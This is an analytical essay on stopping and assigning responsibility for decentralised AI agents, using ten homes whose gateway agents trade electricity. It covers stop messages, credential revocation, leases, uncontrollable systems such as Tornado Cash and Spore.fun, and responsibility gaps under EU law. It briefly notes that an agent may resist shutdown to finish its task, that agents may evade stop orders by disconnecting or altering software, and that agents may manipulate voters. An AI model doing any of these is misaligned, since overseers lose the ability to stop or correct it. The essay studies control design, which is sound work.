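| Local leaders | Its leader gives it no more work | Every leader stops, and nobody replaces them | One leader breaks contact with the others | The leader's record shows what to reverse | Leaders pass the update on |
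| Peers | Its operator stops it, or every partner refuses it | An order reaches every agent, and all obey | Agents cut every link across the boundary | Each pair settles its own dealings | Every operator installs it |
| Shared workspace | Members ignore its entries and reassign its tasks | Members freeze every copy of the record | Members split the record and merge it later | A new entry corrects the old one, unless somebody has acted on it | The record announces it, and every operator installs it |
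| Market | Traders refuse its bids and replace it in open contracts | The auctioneer closes the auction, or every trader stops | Traders refuse contracts across the boundary | A refund or an opposite trade | Every operator installs it |
| Local rules | Its operator stops it, and its neighbours adjust | Somebody changes the signal that all agents react to, or cuts the power | Somebody separates the devices physically | Rarely possible, since no record links cause and effect | Every operator installs it, and old and new rules may clash meanwhile |

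Homes are easiest to isolate when they have few links. To cut homes 8, 9 and 10 off from the other seven, the residents would have to break 21 links (3 × 7) if every home deals with every other, but only two if the three homes follow a local leader. If each home has three partners, they would have to break between five and nine links, depending on which three homes they isolate. So the arrangements that cope best with Byzantine agents are also the hardest to divide in an emergency.

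### Passing on a stop message

Without a server, an order to stop can travel over the links that the agents already use:

1. Somebody with authority to stop the street signs a message containing the names of the agents, the time and a serial number.
2. Each gateway that receives the message checks the signature against a key stored in advance. It also checks the serial number, so that nobody can reuse an old order.
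3. It forwards the message to its other partners before it does anything else.
4. It refuses new trades, completes or cancels the current ones and leaves the battery in a safe state.
5. It returns a signed confirmation. A small program stays on to pass the order to neighbours that reconnect later.

If each home has three partners, an order sent by home 1 reaches the other nine homes in two steps. The homes send 21 messages in total, 12 of them to homes that already have the order. Two homes that refuse to forward the order can't stop it from reaching the rest, but a home whose three partners all refuse will never receive it.

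The key is a risk because a thief who copied it could shut down the street's system. The residents could require signatures from two of three keyholders, but finding a second keyholder at night would delay a real emergency stop. A missing confirmation, like any other missing reply, could have several explanations.

An AI agent may also resist shutdown, since stopping would prevent it from finishing its task. The program that carries out a shutdown order therefore has to run outside the agent, as the OpenShell supervisor does.

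### Withdrawing credentials

The neighbours don't need home 4's cooperation if trading requires a credential that somebody else issues:

1. The issuer adds the number of home 4's credential to a signed list of withdrawn credentials.
2. The other homes download the list at regular intervals.
3. Before each trade, a buyer checks the seller's credential and looks for its number on the latest list.
4. If the number is there, the buyer refuses the trade and closes any connection it had already opened.

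Home 4's agent keeps running and still controls its own battery, but it has no other agent to trade with. If another agent sells on home 4's behalf, buyers also have to check the credential that agent's permission comes from.

Withdrawing a credential takes effect only when the buyers have the new list. If they download it at midnight and the issuer withdraws the credential at 18:00, home 4 can keep cheating for 12 half-hour slots. One buyer could lose $7.20 (12 × 60 cents). Hourly downloads would cut that to two slots and $1.20. The homes also need a rule for when the list is unavailable. If they refuse all trades, anyone who blocks the list can stop the market, and if they accept all trades, home 4 benefits from blocking it.

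### Leases

A lease is a permission that lapses unless it is renewed. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 for computers that kept copies of shared files. For an agent, a lease reverses the usual default, because the agent stops unless somebody acts to keep it going:

1. A renewal service signs a lease that names the gateway, what it may do and when the permission ends.
2. Software outside the agent checks the lease before every trade.
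3. The gateway asks for a new lease well before the old one expires.
4. To stop the agent, the service refuses to renew.
5. When the lease expires, the gateway stops trading.

Suppose the ten homes have 15-minute leases and renew them every five minutes. At 18:00, the residents decide to stop home 4, but its connection to the renewal service has just failed and no stop message gets through. If the gateway is compliant, it stops by 18:15.

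Suppose the renewal service fails at 18:00 and recovers at 19:00. All ten homes stop by 18:15, although none is at fault, and each loses at least 45 minutes of trading. Early renewal protects them only from outages shorter than ten minutes.

The table shows how lease length changes both results, assuming every home has just renewed and gateways renew after a third of the lease.

| Lease | Longest time an unreachable agent goes on trading | Trading time lost by ten homes in a one-hour outage | Renewals per day |
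|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 9 hours 10 minutes | 8,640 |
| 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 7 hours 30 minutes | 2,880 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | None | 720 |
| 1 day | 1 day | None | 30 |

A longer lease reduces the expected cost as long as

*a* × *h* < *N* × *n* × *c*

Here *a* is the number of times a year a faulty agent is out of reach until its lease expires, and *h* is the harm it does per minute. *N* is the number of outages a year that last longer than the lease, *n* is the number of homes, and *c* is what each home loses per minute without trading. Suppose a faulty agent is out of reach once a year and does 20 cents of harm a minute, while ten homes each lose half a cent a minute when they can't trade. Making the lease a minute longer then adds 20 cents a year in harm and saves 5 cents for every outage that outlasts the lease, so it is worth doing if there are more than four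 such outages a year. This calculation suits small, steady losses. If an agent can do irreversible damage in seconds, even a five-minute lease is far too long.

The street could also use three renewal services and require signatures from any two. If each is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, renewal fails only about 0.03 per cent of the time, and no single service can stop the street by failing to sign. Neighbours should check each other's leases by their own clocks, so that if Home 4 altered its software to ignore the expiry time, it would still find no buyers.

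### Leases built into the chip

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a lease that the hardware enforces. A signed licence gives an agent a computing budget and an expiry date, and the chip checks both without contacting a network. The budget matters because a disconnected agent can do a lot before its licence expires. A lease on the street could similarly end after 15 minutes or 5 kilowatt-hours, whichever came first.

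The people an agent affects decide whether to renew its licence. They spend a special currency for or against it, and the mechanism adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total. Five supporters who spend 4 units each produce a score of 100, because (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who spends 36 units produces a score of 36. Many small contributions can therefore outweigh a larger sum from one person. An agent needs a larger margin to start than to continue, and it cannot exceed an independently certified safety limit, however much support it has.

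The scheme assumes that every voter is a distinct, verified person, so fake identities would undermine it. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm, and regard the agent manipulating voters as the main unsolved problem. Voters could also misuse the scheme on the street, where nine households could vote to stop a neighbour just for selling more cheaply.

Much of the hardware doesn't exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 hardware controls and lists on-chip metering, which counts a chip's calculations, among those that still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Household gateways can already use leases in ordinary software, but their owners can remove the leases.

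### What a disconnected device should do

A device that loses contact can halt, continue with reduced powers or carry on as before. The right choice depends on what happens if the device does nothing and how quickly its information goes out of date.

If contact is lost, a home's heating should continue with reduced powers. Turning it off would be harmless for an hour but could freeze the pipes over a winter weekend. Leaving the agent in full control is also risky, because it might follow an old price forecast and heat at the worst time. A simple thermostat can hold a minimum temperature without the agent, with a separate cut-out to prevent overheating. When contact returns, a random delay in each heater would prevent a new peak in demand.

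A self-driving vehicle that loses contact with everyone who could stop it shouldn't complete a three-hour journey, but it also can't safely halt in the middle of a motorway. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would cover 25 kilometres before a 15-minute lease expired. When the lease expires, the vehicle should slow down, drive to a safe place and park, so everything it needs for those steps has to be on board.

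A trading agent that loses its connection should make no new deals but keep its existing ones. If home 4 has sold 3 kilowatt-hours to home 6 for the next slot, stopping delivery would deprive home 6 of power it had bought. If the agent kept trading, it could sell power based on an outdated list of commitments.

If the renewal service is on the internet, the leases would prevent the street from trading over a local link during an internet outage. Local trading during outages was one reason for putting agents on gateways. The residents could run the renewal service on three of their own gateways, or allow only very small trades during an outage.

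Deliberate disconnection is a problem under any of these rules. If losing contact halts a device, an attacker can halt it by jamming its connection. If the device keeps running as before, its operator can avoid a stop order by unplugging the network cable. A disconnected device should therefore never have more freedom than a connected one.

### When a known operator cannot stop the system

All these mechanisms work only if somebody can still change the running system. Hu and Rong call the loss of this ability the "incapacitation gap", which can exist even when investigators know exactly who built or launched the system. They distinguish it from the accountability gap, in which nobody can identify a responsible party.

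Their main example of the incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain. Users pay cryptocurrency into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a different address, which hides where the money came from. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash*, the pool runs on smart contracts (programs stored on the blockchain) that the developers could not change after launch.

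Tornado Cash's contracts kept working throughout US sanctions and the prosecution of one of its developers. The US Treasury imposed the sanctions in August 2022, alleging that criminals had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion. Dutch police arrested the developer, Alexey Pertsev, the same month. A court sentenced him to 64 months in prison in May 2024, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*.

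Some of the legal pressure has since eased. Mondaq's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* reports that a US appeals court found the Treasury had exceeded its authority, and Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* reports that the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025. In August 2025, a jury convicted the co-founder Roman Storm on one count but could not agree on two more serious ones. His retrial on those two counts will begin on 26 April 2027 unless the judge acquits him first.

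Tornado Cash is still in use. Barrington (2026) reported on 18 November, in *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*, that the thief had begun sending tens of millions of dollars through it.

Hu and Rong cite research showing that transaction volume fell sharply while the sanctions lasted because intermediaries complied. An overseer who cannot switch a system off may therefore still be able to greatly reduce its use. Tornado Cash is also much simpler than an AI agent. It is a fixed program that needs no language model, and its users pay to run it for each transaction.

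Spore.fun is a closer comparison because its agents use language models, but the evidence that nobody can stop them is weaker. Hu and Rong (2026) describe the agents as beyond their creators' control. However, their earlier field study, *Spore in the Wild* (2025), reported from interviews with the developers that they had a "kill switch" that could end any agent at will. The developers also rewrote the launch procedure when outside traders kept buying up new agents' tokens and ruining their launches. Unless the developers later gave up the switch, running the agents on sealed hardware has not removed human control.

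The agents also depended on the social network X, where they found buyers for their tokens. X limited each account to 2,400 posts a day and could suspend it. The agents had to pay rent for their computing too, and Phala, whose servers host them, says they must be profitable to survive. An agent could reproduce if the total value of its token reached $500,000, and otherwise had to shut itself down after a set period, such as 14 days. The original agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

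On 27 November 2026, the original agent's tokens were worth about $61,600 in total, an eighth of the level required for reproduction. CoinMarketCap's *Spore.fun price* shows that the price had fallen 99.92 per cent from its peak and that trading over the previous 24 hours came to less than seven cents. These figures don't show whether the agent is still running, but it can hardly be paying its rent from new demand for its token.

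### The "no off-switch" concern

In July 2025, Kryś, Sharma and Egan raised a similar concern about training in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They distinguish distributed training, in which one coordinator manages the work across several data centres, from decentralised training, in which many people contribute computers and nobody coordinates the whole. If a fully peer-to-peer system loses a processor, the others reorganise and continue, and a replacement gets its instructions from its peers. This makes the system reliable, but it also means that seizing a few machines would do little to stop the training. Kryś and colleagues warn that running a model this way could also leave authorities with no obvious point of intervention.

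No training system was fully decentralised at the time. The technique has since advanced, and Hu and Rong cite Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that peers trained over the public internet.

One reply is that such systems still need hardware, money and network access, and that authorities can put pressure on all three. Kryś and colleagues themselves argue that new training methods reduce communication between machines but not the total amount of computing, and that running a powerful model at scale still takes specialised chips that few people can afford. They expect large companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful. The hardware argument is convincing for large models, but it doesn't apply to ten gateways that already run small ones.

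Cutting off an agent's money is a less dependable way to stop it. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, notes that services such as Venice.ai already sell the use of open-weight models for cryptocurrency, without requiring an account. An agent with its own funds could buy computing there, but it would still have to earn an income, which most of the Spore.fun agents failed to do for long. However, the market cut off their income, and an overseer can't count on that happening when an agent becomes dangerous.

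Companies such as X, internet providers and domain name registrars have some power over agents that need the public internet, because they control network access. If cut off, even an agent that can move to another service loses time and perhaps customers. The street's agents could avoid this altogether by trading over their local link.

The "no off-switch" concern is therefore strongest for fixed programs on a blockchain and for small models on many people's own devices. It is weaker for agents that need a large model, a steady income and a public audience. For the ten homes, the remaining option is for the grid company to end the trading by disconnecting the street, which would also cut off the households' mains supply. The agents could still keep running for about three weeks, because a full 10-kilowatt-hour battery would power a 20-watt gateway for 500 hours.

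## Who answers for what the system does

Stopping a system doesn't help the people it has already harmed. They want an explanation and usually some money, and in a decentralised system it can be hard to say who owes them either. This is partly because operators can be anonymous, but the difficulty also arises on the street, where everybody knows who each agent belongs to.

### A blackout from ten permitted trades

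Homes 6 to 10 get their electricity through one stretch of cable, which trips if it carries more than 62 kilowatts. On a mild winter evening, ordinary use in the five homes totals 15 kilowatts. For the slot that starts at six, homes 1 to 5 each sell battery power to two of these five homes, making ten trades. Each trade adds 5 kilowatts of car charging, so the total reaches 65 kilowatts (15 + 10 × 5). The cable trips, and the outage costs the five homes $60 each.

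No agent broke a rule. Each household had allowed its agent to trade up to 10 kilowatts at a time, every seller had the electricity it sold, and no agent knew the cable's limit or saw any trades except its own two. Nine trades would have come to 60 kilowatts, and the power would have stayed on. An investigator with complete logs could establish all of this and still not know who should pay.

An action contributes causally to an outcome if it helps to bring it about. All ten trades contributed, since the cable would have held if any one of them had not been made. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame. A storm can cause a blackout without deserving blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes moral responsibility from causation and from the duties of a role, such as a lawyer's duties to a client. Accountability is a duty to explain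 what happened and remedy the harm. It can exist without causal contribution or moral responsibility, as when an insurer owes money for a fire that it neither caused nor could have prevented.

### The problem of many hands

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) described the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson proposed judging each person separately, with close attention to their excuses, and rejected the usual responses of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group.

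Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. One common excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuses one person, it excuses everybody in turn, and nobody is responsible.

On a colder evening, ordinary use on the street is 25 kilowatts, so the ten trades bring the total to 75. Without any one trade, the cable would still have carried 70 kilowatts and tripped, so each household can truthfully claim that its trade made no difference. Thompson therefore also counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary without the other actions that made it redundant. With only eight trades, the total would have been 65 kilowatts, and each of the eight would have been necessary to trip the cable.

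Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without foreseeing that exact mistake, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Similarly, engineers have known about shared peaks in demand since at least HOMEBOTS, so the makers of the gateways can hardly call an overloaded cable unforeseeable.

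Thompson accepts that this approach has a limit. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, the harm can exceed the sum of what each individual deserves blame for. On the street, ten households each did something that would have been harmless alone. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* also describes a forward-looking form of the problem, which arises when a group has to act together to get something done. Somebody needed to compare the ten trades with the cable's limit before six o'clock, but no one was responsible for doing so.

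### Three ways to assign the blackout

One option is to blame whoever acted last. Home 9 bought from home 4 at 17:58, and that tenth trade took the total past the limit. But it was no larger than the other nine trades, which neither home could see. If the two homes had traded at noon, another pair would have been last. Penalising the last pair would encourage households to trade earlier, not less. The logs may not even show which trade came last. Hu and Rong cite Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system while having little control over it. Blaming the household in home 9 would put it in that position.

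Another option is to divide responsibility by causal contribution, but the result depends on the measure:

| Measure of one trade's contribution | Mild evening | Cold evening |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided if only that trade had not happened | 100% for each trade, 1,000% in total | 0% for each trade |
| Share of the traded power | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all power on the cable | 7.7%, with 23% for ordinary use | 6.7%, with 33% for ordinary use |

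Shares based on traded power at least add up to 100 per cent. If buyer and seller split each trade's share, every home owes $30 of the $300. But traded power doesn't measure fault, so home 7 would still owe $30 if its agent had ignored a warning from the grid company. In Thompson's example, an oil executive's failures contributed less to a disaster than the actions of workers on the rig, but the executive may still count as one of the main causes if those failures breached a duty.

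Nobody set up the system as a whole, so the residents have no single designer to blame. Each household bought a gateway, three makers wrote software that works properly in a single home, and the grid company laid the cable before anybody on the street traded. Thompson warns that a search for designers often leads back to the problem of many hands. Some designers have left, some knew about the fault but couldn't fix it, and others could have fixed it but didn't know. The makers are still better candidates for blame than home 9, because they could have added a check on the cable's load. But each maker can reply that its own gateways accounted for only part of that load.

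Keeping a delegating agent responsible for its contractor doesn't help either, because no agent in this case delegated anything.

### The responsibility gap

Each agent in the blackout behaved as its household would have expected, whereas *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is about single machines that do something nobody expected.

He starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

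Matthias then imagines a vehicle on Mars that a technician steers from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes, a sandstorm blocks the view and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns which terrain is easy to cross by storing images of the ground it has covered. If this vehicle falls into a hole, it does so without a command from the operator, and the programmer can argue that the software was sound and that the decision depended on what the vehicle had learned on Mars.

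Matthias's more everyday example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so its maker can't remove them all in advance. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for the growing class of machine actions that nobody has enough control over to be responsible for them. He considers it unrealistic to give up such machines.

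The argument applies only partly to a household gateway. The model's weights normally stay fixed after installation, so it doesn't learn the way the lift does. But an agent that keeps notes and responds to nine others can still do things that neither its maker nor its household could have predicted.

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, either nobody is to blame for a harm, or the blame is indirect and falls on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine. They locate the fault in building machines that expose people to too much risk. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call this a control gap, a mismatch between the control an agent exercises and the control it ought to have. The term describes the blackout well, since nobody controlled the load on the cable,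 though somebody should have.

Their objection is incomplete, because people who suffer a harm that is nobody's fault may still need an explanation and compensation. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish gaps in blame, moral accountability, public accountability and the active duty to prevent harm. Showing that nobody deserves blame addresses only the first. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias himself pointed to human power as part of the problem and linked closing the responsibility gap to tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

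### When an authority has nobody to address

Hu and Rong's accountability gap is more radical, because no identifiable person is left to hold responsible. They argue that existing ways of governing AI, from licences to prison sentences, assume that an authority can identify somebody, detect whether they follow the rules, exercise power over them, and get them to change what the system does.

The examples of failure mostly involve blockchains and sealed hardware. Courts have tried serving legal papers on unknown people by sending digital tokens to their blockchain addresses, but this doesn't reveal who they are. Sealed hardware prevents detection, and activity can move abroad, as Bitcoin mining did after China banned it in 2021.

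The owner of an ordinary edge system, by contrast, is usually known, because a household buys its gateway and a company buys its robots. The table shows separately how edge placement, peer control and anonymous ownership affect each premise.

| Premise | Edge placement | Peer control | Anonymous ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authority can identify somebody | Holds, because the device is in somebody's house | Holds for each agent, but a joint outcome may involve many people | Fails |
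| It can detect breaches | Weaker, because no model provider keeps a log | Weaker, because all agents can follow their rules while the group causes harm | Holds for visible actions, but nobody can link them to a person |
| It has power over that person | Holds, because the house is in one country | Weaker if the peers are in several countries | Usually fails, because nobody knows where the person is |
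| That person can change the system | Holds, because the owner can unplug the device | Partly holds, because each owner controls only one agent | Fails unless the owner comes forward |

Only anonymous ownership leaves an authority with no one to address. Edge placement mainly makes breaches harder to detect, and peer control means an authority may have to persuade ten people instead of one. The street therefore has a problem of many hands but no accountability gap in Hu and Rong's sense, though it would have one if it admitted the fake home 11.

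The premise about changing the system can also fail when the owner is known, which is the incapacitation gap that Tornado Cash illustrates.

### The Accountability Horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to prove that knowing who the owners are is not always enough to assign responsibility either. In their model, participants (people or AI agents) influence one another, and each can hold a share of the responsibility for an outcome.

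Two of their measures of autonomy matter for the theorem:

- Executive autonomy, *x*, is the probability that an AI agent acts outside the range its human supervisor would approve.
- Epistemic autonomy, *e*, is the proportion of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains when one knows the supervisor's beliefs. It is 0 if the supervisor's beliefs settle the agent's and 1 if the two are unrelated.

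Multiplying them gives the agent's compound autonomy. The theorem uses *a*, the lowest value among all AI agents that belong to a loop of influence with at least one person.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four conditions for a legitimate way of assigning responsibility:

- Attributability: participants bear responsibility only if their actions changed the probability of the outcome.
- Foreseeability: a participant's share can't exceed the probability that the participant could have given the outcome when acting.
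- Non-vacuity: at least one participant's share reaches a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100 per cent.

If the smallest loop that contains both a person and an AI agent has *n* participants, the threshold is

1 − 1/*n*

This is 0.5 for a loop of two, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. The theorem states that if *a* is above the threshold, no set of shares can meet all four conditions for every type of outcome. The proof runs as follows:

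1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop. Under attributability, only they can bear responsibility for such an outcome.
2. To predict it, each member has to predict an AI agent whose behaviour is partly hidden. Tibebu and Shemtaga infer that no member can give the outcome a probability above 1 − *a*.
3. Foreseeability therefore limits each share to 1 − *a*, and all the shares together to *n*(1 − *a*).
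4. When *a* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, that total is less than 1, which contradicts completeness.

Suppose the household in home 4 changes its settings after seeing its agent's trades, and the agent responds to the new settings. The household and the agent then form a loop of two. If *x* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.75, *a* is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5. Each can bear at most 40 per cent of the responsibility, so 20 per cent is left over. The household's limit matters because an AI agent can't apologise or pay from its own pocket in any ordinary sense.

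Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that transparency and audits can't solve the problem at a fixed level of autonomy. But if the household sees more of what its agent knows and *e* falls to 0.6, then *a* falls to 0.48, which is below the threshold. By their definitions this reduces autonomy, although most people would call it better oversight.

Tibebu and Shemtaga work through three invented cases. A hospital's AI agents have a compound autonomy of 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.67 for a loop of three. A trading firm's agents reach 0.621, and raising that to 0.7 would leave 10 per cent of the responsibility unassigned. In a government office, officials review the output of AI systems but give them no feedback in the same round of decisions, so there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply at any level of autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random systems, all of which matched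 the formula. They acknowledge that this checks the model's internal consistency, not whether it fits real systems.

### Problems with the theorem

Step 2 is the weakest part of the proof. Hidden behaviour limits how much a participant can learn about an outcome, but it doesn't by itself limit the outcome's probability. If the cable tripped on nine evenings out of ten, a household could assign a blackout a probability of 0.9 without knowing anything about the agents' plans. An intermediate formula in the paper's appendix includes this ordinary probability, but the final limit leaves it out without a full explanation.

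Rare accidents cause a different problem. If each household could have foreseen a 3 per cent chance of the blackout, the foreseeability condition limits each share of responsibility to 3 per cent. Ten households can then bear at most 30 per cent between them, which leaves 70 per cent unassigned. The condition alone creates this gap, since the result would be the same if ten people had made the trades by hand. The paper also claims that a legitimate assignment always exists below the threshold, but this is true only if the participants' foresight adds up to at least 100 per cent.

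The theorem is also of little help with the case that prompted the question, because if the ten agents traded without any person responding to them that evening, no loop included a person. Under the theorem, large loops are easier to govern than small ones because every extra participant can take a further share, whereas Thompson's problem gets worse as more people take part.

Human institutions don't consistently meet the four conditions. Courts can hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, as Tibebu and Shemtaga point out, even if each foresaw only a small chance of it. An insurer pays for damage it didn't cause, which violates attributability if a share of responsibility includes a duty to pay. Society assigned no one responsibility for the loss of Matthias's first Mars vehicle, which violates completeness. The commission that investigated the attacks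 of 11 September 2001 deliberately blamed no individual, so its report arguably fails non-vacuity. Thompson criticises that decision, arguing that later officials learn too little from a report that assigns no personal responsibility.

When Tibebu and Shemtaga require the shares to add up to only 80 per cent, the threshold for a loop of two rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, as in some Ubuntu and Confucian thinking, the impossibility disappears. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning about deriving exact individual shares from causes and foresight, and it doesn't rule out accountability by other methods.

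### Assigning responsibility in advance

The strongest reply is that people can attach responsibility to a role before anything goes wrong, so nobody has to reconstruct it from causes afterwards. Thompson calls this prospective design responsibility. After a failure, investigators separate individual errors from faults in the organisation's structure. Named people then get the job of monitoring that structure and changing it or recommending changes. If they neglect the job, it is clear whom to blame for the next disaster, however many others contributed to it. Thompson admits the irony of adding still more people, but their duties are clearer.

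In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Patrick Taylor Smith (2022) argues that institutions can assign responsibility fairly without measuring each person's moral contribution. For example, a weapon's manufacturer might compensate victims while the commander who used it loses a promotion. Smith says people should look for fair rules by asking which rules they would accept if they didn't know whether they would be an executive, a politician or a young lieutenant.

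The residents could do something similar without knowing whose home will go dark:

- A cable keeper watches the load, refuses trades that would take it above 60 kilowatts and explains any blackout.
- Each maker corrects its software if a gateway ignores a refusal.
- A fund compensates the homes that lose power. At 100 trades a day, a levy of one cent per trade would raise $365 a year, enough for one $300 blackout.

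The keeper would have to explain why the tenth trade went ahead, and the fund would pay for the blackout without anyone having to work out which trade caused it. The keeper needs real power to refuse trades, or the role would only create another moral crumple zone. Thompson also wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but these requirements can conflict. A resident who understands the street's trading probably takes part in it, while an engineer from the grid company may know only the load on the cable.

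Somebody still has to create the role of keeper. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises this objection about automated cars, whose parts and software often come from networks of developers with no clear hierarchy. Without one well-integrated organisation, it is hard to settle in advance who is in command. The street has ten households and three makers, and any of them could refuse to recognise the keeper. Reid and colleagues likewise warn of failures that no single organisation's controls can cover. The grid company may be the best candidate to appoint a keeper, because it owns the cable and can measure the total load without reading anybody's messages.

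*Responsibility Before Freedom* offers a default that needs no new office. People who use a machine to pursue their own goals lend it their right to act, so they answer for what it does. Two households would then answer for every trade. This works well for the double sale, where home 4's household would owe home 9 its money. For the blackout, ten households would each bear a small share of the responsibility, so the street would still need the keeper and the fund.

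Both arrangements depend on knowing who the participants are. An anonymous agent can pay a levy or a deposit before it trades, but once it disappears, nobody can make it explain a blackout or pay for damage that the fund doesn't cover.

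## What the law assumes about operators

A cable keeper or a compensation fund exists only if somebody sets it up. Some legal duties apply whether or not anyone volunteers, but they fall on particular parties, such as the company that sells an AI system or the organisation that uses it. A decentralised system may have no such party.

If the ten homes are in the European Union, two laws matter most. The AI Act sets duties meant to prevent harm, and the revised Product Liability Directive determines who pays for damage.

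### Providers and deployers

The AI Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains both definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

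A household that runs a trading agent at home is therefore probably not a deployer. Its electricity sales could become a professional activity if they grew into a business, but a few 60-cent trades with neighbours hardly amount to one.

The exception matters because deployers must do much of the daily supervision of "high-risk" systems, the category with the strictest rules. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. The provider must design the system so that people can understand it, override it and stop it in a safe state.

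*Regulating AI Agents* identifies a weakness in this division even where a deployer exists. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to implement the specified measures. On the street, there may be no deployer. The drafters knew that an AI system can affect people other than its user, since the European Commission's *Recital 13* mentions this in the same passage as the exception for personal use.

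The Act also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or come under its bans or transparency rules. But a resident who adapts open software may take on a provider's duties, though lawmakers probably did not have people with home gateways in mind. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, and the exception for personal use covers only deployers. Anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk also becomes its provider.

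### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices, such as some forms of social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Help staff to understand the AI they work with | 2 February 2025 |
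| Mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Logging, human oversight and the other high-risk duties, for listed uses such as critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Duties on the companies behind general-purpose models also already apply. But as of December 2026, the Act doesn't yet require anyone to log the street's trades or provide a stop button.

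If a maker has sold at least one unit of a model before the high-risk duties start to apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A gateway launched in November 2027 could therefore be exempt for years.

### Whether a trading agent is high-risk

Electricity supply counts as critical infrastructure, but the high-risk rules cover only the AI systems that serve as its safety components. Under the July amendment, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or that would endanger them if it failed. Software used solely for convenience, automation or better performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

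An agent that only looks for a good price probably doesn't meet this definition. Software that did the cable keeper's job and refused trades that would overload the cable probably would, because preventing an overload is a safety function. Adding this safeguard could therefore give the residents more legal duties than trading without it.

The definition fits the blackout badly for another reason. It depends on what happens when a component fails, and in the blackout none did.

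Even if the agents were high-risk, the Act might not require anyone to report the blackout. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of fundamental rights rules; or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A tripped cable that costs five homes $60 each probably meets none of these conditions.

More ordinary systems are also hard to classify. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a study in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI. General-purpose agents are even harder to classify because their makers don't know what people will use them for. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a disclaimer alone doesn't keep such an agent out of the high-risk category if the provider's other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

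### Liability for defective software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Gateways sold before then remain under the rules from 1985.

The new Directive treats software as a product. A recital, reproduced by the online law collection Lexaris, applies this to software on a device or in the cloud and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Liability doesn't depend on carelessness, but the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it.

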